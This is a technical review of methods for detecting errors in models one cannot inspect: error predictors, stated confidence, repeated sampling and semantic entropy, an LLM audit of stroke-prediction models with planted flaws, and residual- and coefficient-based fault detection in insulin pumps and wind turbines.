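A newly bought model has no record of mistakes, so it would help if an error predictor could learn from other models' records. Xiao and colleagues built such a predictor, which they call a generalized correctness model. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on the MMLU records of eight language models. Each training example contained a question, a model's response, the model's name and a "yes" or "no" for whether the response was right. The probability that the trained model assigns to "yes" is the estimate c.

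This shared predictor averaged an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors trained on a single model's record. It did better on all eight models, although it saw eight times as many examples as each single-model predictor. It was then tested on answers from two models absent from its training data. For Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. For Qwen3-32B, the two predictors were almost equal (0.877 and 0.876).

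Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, studied which mistakes are most useful for training an error predictor. They recorded whether image classifiers were right or wrong on ordinary images, on images with noise, blur or similar damage, and on adversarial images, which software had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. Error predictors trained on the adversarial images did best on average across all three types. Han and Zhang suggest that these images are more informative because they lie close to the boundaries between the classifier's categories.

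The final predictor, SuperMentor (called an "oracle" in the paper), was trained only on adversarial images. For an ImageNet classifier, the table compares SuperMentor with simply flagging any answer whose top probability is below 0.7. The score is the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of correct answers passed, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Test images | SuperMentor | Top probability |
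|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Damaged (average of four kinds) | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| Adversarial (average of four kinds) | 71.6% | 56.1% |
| Published overall average | 70.4% | 65.1% |

SuperMentor's overall lead came from the adversarial images. Ordinary images are only one of the 25 test conditions in the published average, which also covers several strengths of damage and alteration. Someone who receives the top probability and expects mostly ordinary images would have done better using that probability. For colorectal tissue, however, SuperMentor did best even on ordinary images, with 88.5% compared with 72.5% for the top probability at its best threshold.

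SuperMentor also worked to some extent on kinds of images it was not trained on, scoring about 70% on photographs with altered backgrounds and 62% to 63% on sketches and artistic pictures.

Once trained, SuperMentor needs only the image, but training it requires much more access to the classifier. The researchers used the classifier's weights to make the adversarial images and its logits as an additional training signal. In a separate test, replacing the logits with plain labels lowered performance by less than one percentage point, so the logits may not be necessary. The buyer of a sealed product would still need another way to make the adversarial images.

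### Detecting errors or solving the task?

An error predictor may do well simply because it is better at the task than the monitored model. In a yes-or-no task, predicting errors is hard to separate from doing the task itself, since judging a "yes" to be wrong amounts to answering "no". Keeping the outputs the predictor judges correct and reversing the others would produce a new classifier exactly as accurate as the predictor's judgements.

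GPT-5.4's judgements of Granite Guardian therefore amount to a filter that is 84% accurate. For the other two filters, the figures are 79% and 83%. These three figures are closer together than the filters' own accuracies, and the highest is for Granite Guardian, the least accurate of the three filters on its own. This pattern would make sense if GPT-5.4 mostly decided for itself whether a text was harmful and then checked whether the filter agreed. Faulkner and colleagues did not ask GPT-5.4 to label the texts directly, so their results don't show whether it did this.

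Xiao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained two large language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict their own errors and each other's. Qwen, which answered more MMLU questions correctly (83.5% against 78.3%), predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. When the researchers hid the responses, so that neither predictor could check an answer, the gap almost disappeared (0.753 against 0.747). They conclude that a predictor's knowledge of the subject matters more than any special insight a model has into its own errors.

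Much of a model's ability to detect another model's errors exists before any training on mistakes. Without such training, Qwen3-8B separated Llama3.1-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Training on Llama3.1-8B's record of right and wrong answers raised the AUROC to 0.86, and training on all eight such records raised it to 0.89.

A predictor can still learn something from the records. A shared predictor given only the question reached an AUROC of 0.78. It had no answer to check, so it must have learned which questions language models tend to get wrong. Adding the chosen answer raised the AUROC to 0.85, and adding the full response raised it to 0.89, which suggests that the wording of a response also contains clues. But little of what the predictor learned was specific to one model. When the researchers removed the models' names from the version given the question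 and chosen answer, its AUROC fell by only 0.005.

SuperMentor also seems to have learned which images are hard in general. Its only input is the image, so it makes the same prediction whichever classifier it is checking. After training on one classifier's errors, it flagged 429 of 561 ordinary images that only a second classifier got wrong. Those flags were correct for the second classifier but were all false alarms for the first.

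The reason a detector works affects what a hospital should buy. If the second model catches errors only because it is better at the task, the hospital could use it to replace the first. The hospital would also have no reason to record when the first model was right or wrong, because true labels would be enough to train the second. And the detector would tend to miss errors that both models make, which also limits error detection based on agreement between independent models.

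A fair comparison would start with three copies of the same second model and train them on the same inputs.

| What the copy learns from | What it should be able to detect |
|---|---|
| The true answers | Errors on inputs that it can solve itself |
| Another model's hits and misses | Also errors on inputs that are hard for models in general |
| The monitored model's hits and misses | Also errors that are peculiar to the monitored model |

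The first copy's suspicion score would be 1 minus the probability it assigns to the monitored model's answer. The test would compare how many errors each copy catches at the same false-alarm rate. If the third copy catches no more than the first, the record of mistakes has added nothing to the true labels. If it catches more than the first but no more than the second, it has learned only which inputs are generally difficult.

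The most informative inputs are those on which the first copy makes the same mistake as the monitored model. Suppose the monitored model makes 100 errors, and the first copy answers 70 of those inputs correctly and repeats the other 30 errors. If the third copy flags 20 of those 30 and the second flags 5, the difference is good evidence that the third has learned where this particular model fails. That knowledge is likely to help most with errors that resemble those in the record. To catch an unexpected error, which the record does not contain, a detector would have to rely mainly on solving the task or recognising a hard input.

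## What can be learned by putting queries to the model?

Someone with black-box access can also send the monitored model more queries. Further queries about one input can help a user decide whether to trust the answer. A longer series across many inputs can reveal a flaw that affects a whole group of inputs, ideally before it harms anyone.

### Asking for a confidence score

The easiest extra query is to ask a language model to give, along with its answer, a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be right. The user treats a low number as a sign that the answer may be wrong. This needs only black-box access, because the number is part of the text that the model returns. But the model produces the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may be only weakly related to how often the answers are right.

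A model's stated confidence, like a classifier's top probability, can be far too high and still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An operator can then compensate by raising the threshold for accepting an answer. If confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, no threshold will separate them.

The Brier score penalises both failures. If p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

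Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

and lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% gets 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 commercial models on this measure, using the same 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions for each. Some questions were spatial puzzles or calculations, and some asked for an exact word from a well-known book. The rest asked for facts that a model could only guess, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either around 25% or above 80%.

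Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. A constant stated confidence of 82.7% would have given it a Brier score of 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its stated confidence must have been higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. Part of this improvement may have come from the unguessable facts, for which the better models usually gave a confidence of about 25%. Recognising that a question is unanswerable is probably easier than noticing a slip in a calculation.

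### Asking the same question again

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In repeated sampling, the user asks the question several times and treats an answer as suspicious if the other answers don't support it. This assumes that a well-learned fact will appear each time, while an invented detail will vary.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied this idea to whole passages. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that OpenAI later updated, write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. For each passage, the researchers generated 20 more from the same prompt. In the most accurate version of the method, a language model then compared each original sentence with each of the 20 new passages and judged whether the passage supported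 it. The suspicion score for a sentence is

S = (x_1 + … + x_20) / 20,

where x_n is 0 if passage n supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the verdict is unclear.

Manakul and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity. SelfCheckGPT, a black-box method, scored 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the best grey-box method, which used GPT-3's own word probabilities. Both scores are less impressive given that a random ranking would score 0.73, because most of the sentences contained errors.

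The method took a lot of computation, since checking an average passage of eight sentences required 20 extra passages and about 160 comparisons. Using only four extra passages worked nearly as well, with the correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and the human scores falling from 0.78 to 0.76.

Short answers raise another problem, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deals with this by grouping answers before counting them. A language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, they go into the same group. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

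semantic entropy = −Σ p_c ln p_c.

Suppose a user asks five times where a painter was born. Three answers mean Lyon, one means Nantes and one means Lille, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Five different answers would give ln 5, or about 1.61. Five identical answers give 0, even if the painter was born in Marseille and all five are wrong.

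Semantic entropy describes the question rather than any one answer, so it is 0.95 whether the user originally received "Lyon" or "Lille". A SelfCheckGPT-style score would distinguish between them, since two of the five answers disagree with "Lyon" and four disagree with "Lille".

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions and six language models of the time, with ten answers per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. The version in the example, which only counts answers, performed about as well as one that also used the models' probabilities. The grouping was sometimes wrong, as when it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and so flagged a correct answer.

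Neither method learns from past errors, which is an advantage for catching unexpected ones. Farquhar and colleagues also trained an error predictor on the models' internal activations, but it performed worse when the test questions came from a different collection than the training questions. Semantic entropy doesn't depend on a training collection in this way.

### An audit of Apple's on-device model

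In August 2026, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) compared stated confidence and repeated sampling on a widely used product, the small language model that Apple lets app developers run on its devices. Apps often show the model's output directly to users, without a larger model or a person checking it first. The audit used only the public programming interface, as a developer would.

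On factual questions, the stated confidence of Apple's model averaged 98.8%, yet 68% of its answers were both confident and wrong. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.47, which is no better than chance. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, had the same problem, scoring between 0.47 and 0.52.

Pandey and colleagues then looked for other signs of error that a user might notice. They took 3,019 answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong, and measured 15 visible features, including length, readability and hedging words. A classifier trained on all 15 separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57. A careful reader who didn't already know the answer would therefore have had almost no way to tell which answers were wrong.

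Asking five times worked much better. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on trivia questions and on school mathematics problems.

| Signal | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Length helped only with mathematics, probably because harder problems need longer working.

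The researchers also built a wrapper, a program around the model that withholds an answer when the five samples disagree too much. On 103 factual questions, the model's accuracy was 42.7% without the wrapper. The wrapper kept only 28.2% of the answers, and 82.8% of those were correct. If the wrapper changed none of the answers, the published percentages correspond to these counts.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
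|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Shown | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Total | 59 | 44 | 103 |

The detector's sensitivity was thus 92%, but its false-alarm rate was 45%. Its precision was as high as 73% mainly because the model was wrong so often. At the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the detector would withhold nearly half the answers of a model that was right 95% of the time, and only about one in ten of the withheld answers would be wrong.

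Pandey and colleagues also used questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. On 76 of these, the wrapper reduced the rate of confident invented answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. This is less informative than it sounds. The right response to every question was to refuse or correct the premise, so a wrapper that withheld every answer would have scored even better.

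Generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one, which takes longer and uses more battery power on a phone. Generating them in parallel can reduce the delay. An app could also reserve the check for questions where a wrong answer would do harm, and pass questions whose answers it withholds to a larger model or a search engine. Without this fallback, a user would get no answer to almost three-quarters of the factual questions.

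### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling can't flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time, and it can miss one that the model gives most of the time. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, five samples will all agree on it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. More samples reduce this risk but cost more.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied "self-consistent errors", defined as wrong answers that kept the same meaning in 15 further samples. Semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. This follows almost directly from the definition, because answers with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of zero.

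Tan and colleagues compared models from two families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Repeated sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors. The comparison did not include today's strongest models, so the trend may not extend to them.

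A different model may not share an error that one model repeats, which is a reason to check agreement between models as well as within one. When one of the models repeated a wrong answer, a larger model from the other family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions.

In long answers, an error can also make later errors look more certain, because the model keeps writing text that fits what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. A fixed entropy threshold would therefore catch a smaller share of the follow-on claims, which were nearly four times as numerous. The comparison doesn't show how well entropy still separated the follow-on claims from true ones.

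*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes several newer methods that replace all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity, so that "1998" and "1 October 1998" could count as nearly the same. Another, Semantic Energy, also uses the model's logits and so needs more than black-box access. The paper still lists consistently confident errors as difficult to identify.

### Looking for planted flaws

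A tester learns more by changing a query than by repeating it, because many models contain no randomness and always return the same answer to the same input. If a model predicts a lower risk of death when the tester raises a patient's age, the model probably has an error, and that error is likely to affect many patients.

In November 2026, Liu and Yang tested whether a language model could carry out such an investigation (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, 2026). They used records from a large stroke trial to train eight models, four to predict death within six months and four to predict death or dependency at six months. Each set of four included a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of model built from decision trees. Each model had 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms.

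The researchers made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy, giving 24 flawed models. The flaws changed the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a risk of 50% into 27%.

| Planted flaw | Example | Audits that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | Log-odds lowered by 1 for women who had lost part of their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
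| Reversed risk factor | Older age lowers the predicted risk of death | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible step | Log-odds jump by 1 when systolic blood pressure exceeds 159 | 24 of 24 |

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It received a description of the stroke model's inputs and a tool that returned the model's prediction for any invented patient, but no weights or patient records. It was asked to list problems of the three kinds in the table but was not told that anyone had planted flaws. It audited each of the 24 flawed and 8 original models three times. A typical audit took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool, each of which could test many invented patients.

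GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so this amounts to finding 23 of 24 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra missed only the weakest reversal, which concerned a disorder of spatial perception and changed the log-odds by an average of 0.58 for 18% of patients.

It did find a reversed effect of unconsciousness, which changed predictions for only about 1% of patients but by an average of 3.85. Someone who watched 100 predictions would expect to see about one affected patient, but an auditor that chooses its own queries can include as many unconscious patients as it needs.

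### Too many reports

The audits produced 1,132 reports of problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. Liu and Yang had set the rules for these checks before the first audit. For a subgroup or a step, the effect had to change the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25, enough to raise a risk from 50% to 56%. For a reversed factor, the average effect had to run in the wrong direction. They expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 60% did.

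They then examined the failures using categories that they chose after seeing the results.

| Result | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Present, but below the 0.25 threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Present for some patients only | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

So most of the failed reports described something real. Nearly all the effects in the second row were small steps in the tree-based models, whose predictions move in jumps by design. Their median size was 0.15, which turns a risk of 50% into 54%, and some were much smaller, so few doctors would want to read a list of them.

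GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it, which is useful to someone who already knows that a model is flawed. But 21 of the 24 audits of the original models also listed at least one problem, and the first one listed passed the check in only 6 of them. The original models may have had real flaws, since they learned from real data. Even so, a long list of problems did not indicate a flawed copy, because audits of the original models listed 17 problems on average, compared with 10 for the flawed copies.

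Liu and Yang suggest having a program check each report with further queries before a person reads it. This would need no data on what happened to patients and would remove many trivial or false reports.

A conventional program, written for comparison, searched for the same three kinds of flaw. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The comparison favoured the program, because it had a list of established risk factors and used the same measures as the check, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find unexpected errors, which are of kinds that no instructions would name.

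### What access to weights added

In a small comparison with white-box access, Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra audit the two original neural networks three times each with their weights as well as their predictions. In every audit, it also wrote a surrogate model, a formula meant to reproduce the audited model's log-odds. The formulas explained 95.1% of the variation when it had the networks' weights and 94.7% when it could only query them. The weights added almost nothing to its description of these two networks. Neither network contained a planted flaw, so the comparison can't show whether weights would help to find one.

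Across all 32 models, the formulas explained 97.6% of the variation, compared with 95.9% for a simpler, standard type of formula. But the more complex formulas had a median of 128 terms, which made them too long for a doctor to take in.

Even an accurate description of a model may reveal little about whether its predictions are right. GPT-6 Astra also listed relationships in the original models that it considered medically unexpected. Of 601 such relationships, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Queries can expose a flaw that contradicts established knowledge, such as a reversed effect of age, but the auditor needs data on real patients to recognise a false relationship that looks medically plausible.

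### Searching among images and questions

The stroke models had only 25 inputs, each with a clear meaning. A head scan contains millions of brightness values, and changing them one at a time would reveal very little, so some researchers search through descriptions of the input instead.

In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) searched for failures in AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera video. They described each scene by time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather, which gave 1,440 combinations. A language model chose a combination, and other software turned it into a test video containing an aircraft. The researchers knew the aircraft's path, so they could tell whether AirTrack had missed it.

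After each test, the software updated a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure for untested combinations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. At a fixed share of the steps, the software replaced the language model's choice with the combination that had the highest predicted chance of failure. This found failures faster than replacing its choice at random. Letting the language model decide when to consult the predictions worked less well, partly because it sometimes repeated earlier tests.

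Martin and colleagues also tested the method on a classifier of coloured digits with known gaps in its training data. The search worked better when the training data lacked one whole digit or colour than when it lacked ten random combinations. It relies on patterns, so it can miss isolated failures. It also can't find a failure that depends on something outside the chosen categories, such as dirt on the lens. The scenes came from an image generator, so some failures may reflect unrealistic pictures, and a tester would need to confirm them on real video.

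A search for errors in a language model can generate new questions as it runs. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with questions from existing benchmarks and used GPT-5.2 to generate more. Some of the new questions were on a different topic, and others were slight variations on an earlier question. *PROBELLM* used web searches and code to help establish the right answers.

The software arranged the questions in a tree and chose where to continue with the score

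failure rate + β √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of new questions already tried from one branch, N is the number tried from its parent and β sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose a parent has 12 tries. One branch has produced 6 failures in 10 tries and another has produced 1 in 2. With β = 0.5, their scores are about 0.85 and 1.06, so the search continues with the second branch, about which it has less evidence.

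Huang and colleagues tested 12 language models, which failed on 31% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. The search looked for difficult questions, so these are not error rates for ordinary use. The variety of the failures is more relevant. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about 240 failures on existing benchmarks fell into 4 groups, while about 240 from the search fell into 19. The test questions cost less than 10 cents each on average. But the method works only where someone can verify the right answer, which excludes much of what people ask language models to do.

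### Choosing which answers a person should check

Sometimes only a person can supply the right answer, and that person's time is limited. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues chooses which of a model's confident answers the person should check. It selects from a collection of existing inputs rather than inventing new ones.

The method first sorts the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. A person then checks one case from each group. After that, the method gives priority to groups where checks have found many errors, while still trying groups with few checks. As a group runs out of unchecked cases, the method adjusts its estimate of what remains there.

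One test used the cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, for which all the dogs in the training data were black. Among the animals that the classifier confidently labelled as cats, the method soon focused its checks on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It made fewer checks among white cats, which the classifier usually labelled correctly. The method also did better than an alternative that used the training data to find and check the least familiar inputs.

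The approach assumes, as Lakkaraju and colleagues state, that errors occur in clusters and that the available features distinguish those clusters from correct answers. If either assumption fails, no search can be expected to do better than checking cases at random, which is slow for rare errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of an error that affects 1 input in 1,000, someone would have to check about 3,000 answers. There are also proofs that some flaws can remain undetected after any practical number of queries.

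## How can a model of the physical process expose a fault?

Many monitored systems act on something physical, such as a body, an aircraft or a car, and known equations describe how it responds. A detector can compare the predicted response with the measured one without access to the controller's internals. If an insulin pump records a dose and the person's glucose hardly falls, something may be wrong, whichever program set the dose.

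Engineers can catch a fault by adding hardware, such as a second sensor, or by using analytical redundancy, which compares the existing measurements with calculated values. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* describes why this matters for infusion sets, the tubing that carries insulin from a pump into the skin. They can leak, slip out or break. Pumps can monitor the pressure in the tubing, but *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that many of these faults don't set off the pressure alarm. In a 2025 study of 248 adults by the diabetes research organisation T1D Exchange, up to 89% of pump users had experienced an unexplained glucose level above 250 mg/dL. Among those who had experienced more than one, only about 3% had received a blockage alarm. Not every unexplained high comes from a faulty pump, but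 another detector could catch faults that the pressure alarm misses.

### Watching the prediction error

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL. The person starts at 200 and receives two units, so the model predicts 120. But 20% of the dose never reaches the person, and the sensor reads 136. An alarm for unhealthy glucose levels does not go off, because 136 is healthy. The difference between the measured and predicted values, called the residual, is 16, and a detector can flag it if residuals are normally much smaller.

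Real systems have several variables, and sensors measure only some of them. Control engineers therefore use an observer, a program that runs the equations alongside the real system and corrects its estimates after each reading. If x̂ is the observer's estimate of the system's state, u the commands sent to the system and y the sensor readings, then at time step k

ŷ(k) = C x̂(k) + D u(k) and r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k),

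where the matrices C and D come from the equations and r is the residual. An older technique, the parity-space method, avoids running an observer. As *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) explains, it combines a short window of commands and readings so that the unknown starting state cancels out. The paper traces the method to 1976.

According to the tutorial *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026), a detector can judge each residual on its own, which is quick and works for abrupt faults, or look for a lasting shift across many residuals. In both cases, a lower threshold makes the detector more sensitive but causes more false alarms.

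A test from November 2026 shows how steep the trade-off can be. Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, simulated a farm of seven floating wind turbines and gave every turbine the same simplified model. Their detector combined up to 50 recent residuals into one statistic, which grows when the residuals shift away from zero. To set the threshold, they ran the farm without faults for 600 seconds and recorded the statistic's average μ and standard deviation σ. They then used Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution:

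P(statistic ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

For the turbine that determined the threshold, the allowed probability was about 0.084%, which gives k ≈ 35 standard deviations. About 3 would have been enough if the statistic had followed a bell curve, but the researchers did not trust that assumption and wanted few false alarms, so they accepted the very cautious threshold.

Martín Gómez and colleagues report results for one wind condition, in which their detector found six of nine faults within 0.1 to 6.3 seconds, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. The three it missed were sensors that read 5% or 10% too high. One of these errors was no larger than the normal variation in the residuals. A detector built specifically for the blades had found one of the other two about 12 seconds after the error began. Martín Gómez and colleagues conclude that missing a third of the faults limits their detector's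 use on its own in a safety-critical system, and suggest running it alongside specialised detectors.

### Checking the outputs against a safety rule

Another way to use a model, besides computing residuals, is to write rules for safe behaviour and check whether the system's outputs follow them. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It combines comparisons, such as "glucose is above 70", with logical operators ("and", "or" and "not") and time operators, such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

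A rule in this language has a robustness value as well as a yes-or-no answer. For the rule "glucose is above 70", the robustness at time t is G(t) − 70. Adding "always" to the rule takes the lowest of these values over the period, and adding "eventually" takes the highest. If a person's lowest glucose overnight is 82, the rule "always above 70" has a robustness of 12. If the lowest reading is 65, the robustness is −5 and the system has broken the rule.

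Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, used these values to test systems before deployment. They simulated a system, such as an F-16 flight controller, under many starting conditions and calculated the robustness of each run. They then fitted a surrogate model to predict robustness from the starting conditions, and calculated how far its predictions might be off. If the whole predicted range was above zero, they could call those conditions safe with a chosen probability.

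An output check of this kind can miss faults once the system is running, because the controller keeps the output steady and so also counteracts the symptoms of a fault. *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop* points out that an automated insulin system may counteract a small fault so well that nobody detects it. The glucose curve stays in the safe range, but the controller uses more insulin than usual to keep it there.

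### Refitting the equations

Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023) proposed checking the relation between insulin and glucose directly in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*. In the example above, two units lowered glucose by 64 mg/dL, so each unit appeared to lower it by 32 instead of 40. This coefficient of the model fell by 20%, even though the glucose level looks normal. Maity and colleagues presented a later version, extended to aircraft and cars, at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition in December 2024.

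Estimating a system's coefficients to find faults is an established idea in control engineering. Their contribution is a way to estimate the coefficients when most of the variables are hidden, combined with a statistical rule for deciding when they have changed. Unlike a monitor trained on injected faults, the method needs only error-free runs and an expert who can supply the form of the equations. For insulin they used a simplified version of the Bergman minimal model, a standard description of how insulin affects glucose:

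di/dt = −n i + p₄ u

ds/dt = −p₁ s + p₂ (i − i_b)

dg/dt = −G_b s − p₃ g + m/V

The variable i is insulin in the blood, s is insulin in the fluid between cells, and g is blood glucose, each expressed as a change from its starting value. The inputs are the insulin delivered, u, and the glucose entering the blood from food, m. The constant i_b is the person's overnight insulin level. The first equation describes insulin entering and leaving the blood, the second its movement into the fluid between cells, and the third its effect on glucose. The sensor measures only g, and the detector has to estimate the seven coefficients n, p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, G_b and V.

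It does this with a recurrent neural network, which processes a series one time step after another and carries its state forward. The network has one cell for each variable, and its cells are connected only where the equations contain a corresponding term, whereas an ordinary recurrent network can connect any cell to any other. For instance, the cell for s receives input from the cell for i but not from the cell for g. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections until the network reproduces the measured glucose, and the trained strengths give the equations' coefficients.

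The network moves in steps while the body changes continuously, so the readings must be frequent enough. Maity and colleagues prove that the error stays within a fraction Ψ if the time step τ satisfies

τ ≤ √(2Ψ) / a,

where a is the fastest decay rate in the equations. In their simulated patient this is n, about 0.14 per minute. With a reading every five minutes, as is common for glucose sensors, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 25%. A 1% guarantee would need a reading about once a minute. The actual error may be much smaller than the guarantee, but the papers simply assume that the readings are frequent enough.

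The full procedure has two stages:

1. Before deployment, estimate the coefficients from error-free runs and measure how much they vary from run to run.
2. In operation, estimate them again from new data at regular intervals, and raise an alarm if they have moved further than normal variation allows.

Maity and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy example in which an error begins at time 20. The output check doesn't detect the error until time 30.1, when the system is already unsafe, while the coefficient check flags the stretch of data that starts at 20. The coefficient check can't raise an alarm at exactly time 20, though, because the network needs some data from after the error to estimate new coefficients.

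### How far can a normal coefficient move?

The detector needs a limit for normal variation, and Maity and colleagues set it with a conformal interval. The method takes n error-free runs that played no part in fitting the reference coefficients and gives each a score, such as its largest relative change in any coefficient. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

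where the brackets mean rounding up and α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The score of a new normal run will then be at or below this limit with a probability of at least 1 − α.

The proof relies on counting. If the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. With 99 old runs and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th-lowest score, and a new normal run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. The proof does not assume that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

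The method needs at least 19 runs to give a finite 95% limit. Maity and colleagues had 12 error-free insulin runs and used six to fit the reference coefficients, which left six for the interval. With n = 6 and α = 5%, the limit is the score at position 7 × 0.95 = 6.65, which rounds up to 7. There are only six scores, so the limit is not finite.

Maity and colleagues obtained an interval anyway because they entered the wrong number in the formula. Fan and colleagues' formula starts by halving the total number of runs before the split, but Maity and colleagues entered 6 instead of 12, which gave position 4. The six residues (each run's score minus the score of the reference coefficients) ranged from −0.0168 to 0.0328, and the fourth was 0.0048. They widened this range by 0.0048 at each end, which gave an interval from −0.0216 to 0.0376.

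They describe this as a 95% interval, but based on rank alone, a seventh normal run has only a 5 in 7 chance (71%) of falling between the lowest and highest of the other six. The extra margin raises that chance by an unknown amount.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee is an average over all possible sets of runs. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how coverage varies between those sets. By this formula, an interval from 19 runs covers 95% of normal cases on average, but has about a 14% chance of covering less than 90%. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on one detector would therefore need many more runs than the minimum.

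### An insulin dose that partly fails to arrive

The main test case was the cartridge fault described earlier, which affected the Medtronic 670G, a commercial automated insulin system. According to Maity and colleagues, the pump's logs did not record the fault. The person would notice only that their glucose stayed high, and might request more insulin or report a meal they had not eaten, which they call a phantom meal. If the blocked insulin then arrived with the extra dose, glucose could fall dangerously low.

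In one simulated run, the fault blocked 20% of the dose and released it after 150 minutes. The table compares the estimated coefficients with the simulator's settings.

| Coefficient | Simulator's setting | Estimate with 20% blocked | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.00 |
| p₂ | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.06 |
| p₃ | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.36 |
| p₄ | 0.050 | 0.065 | 0.30 |
| n | 0.1406 | 0.1404 | 0.00 |
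| V | 199.6 | 268.55 | 0.35 |
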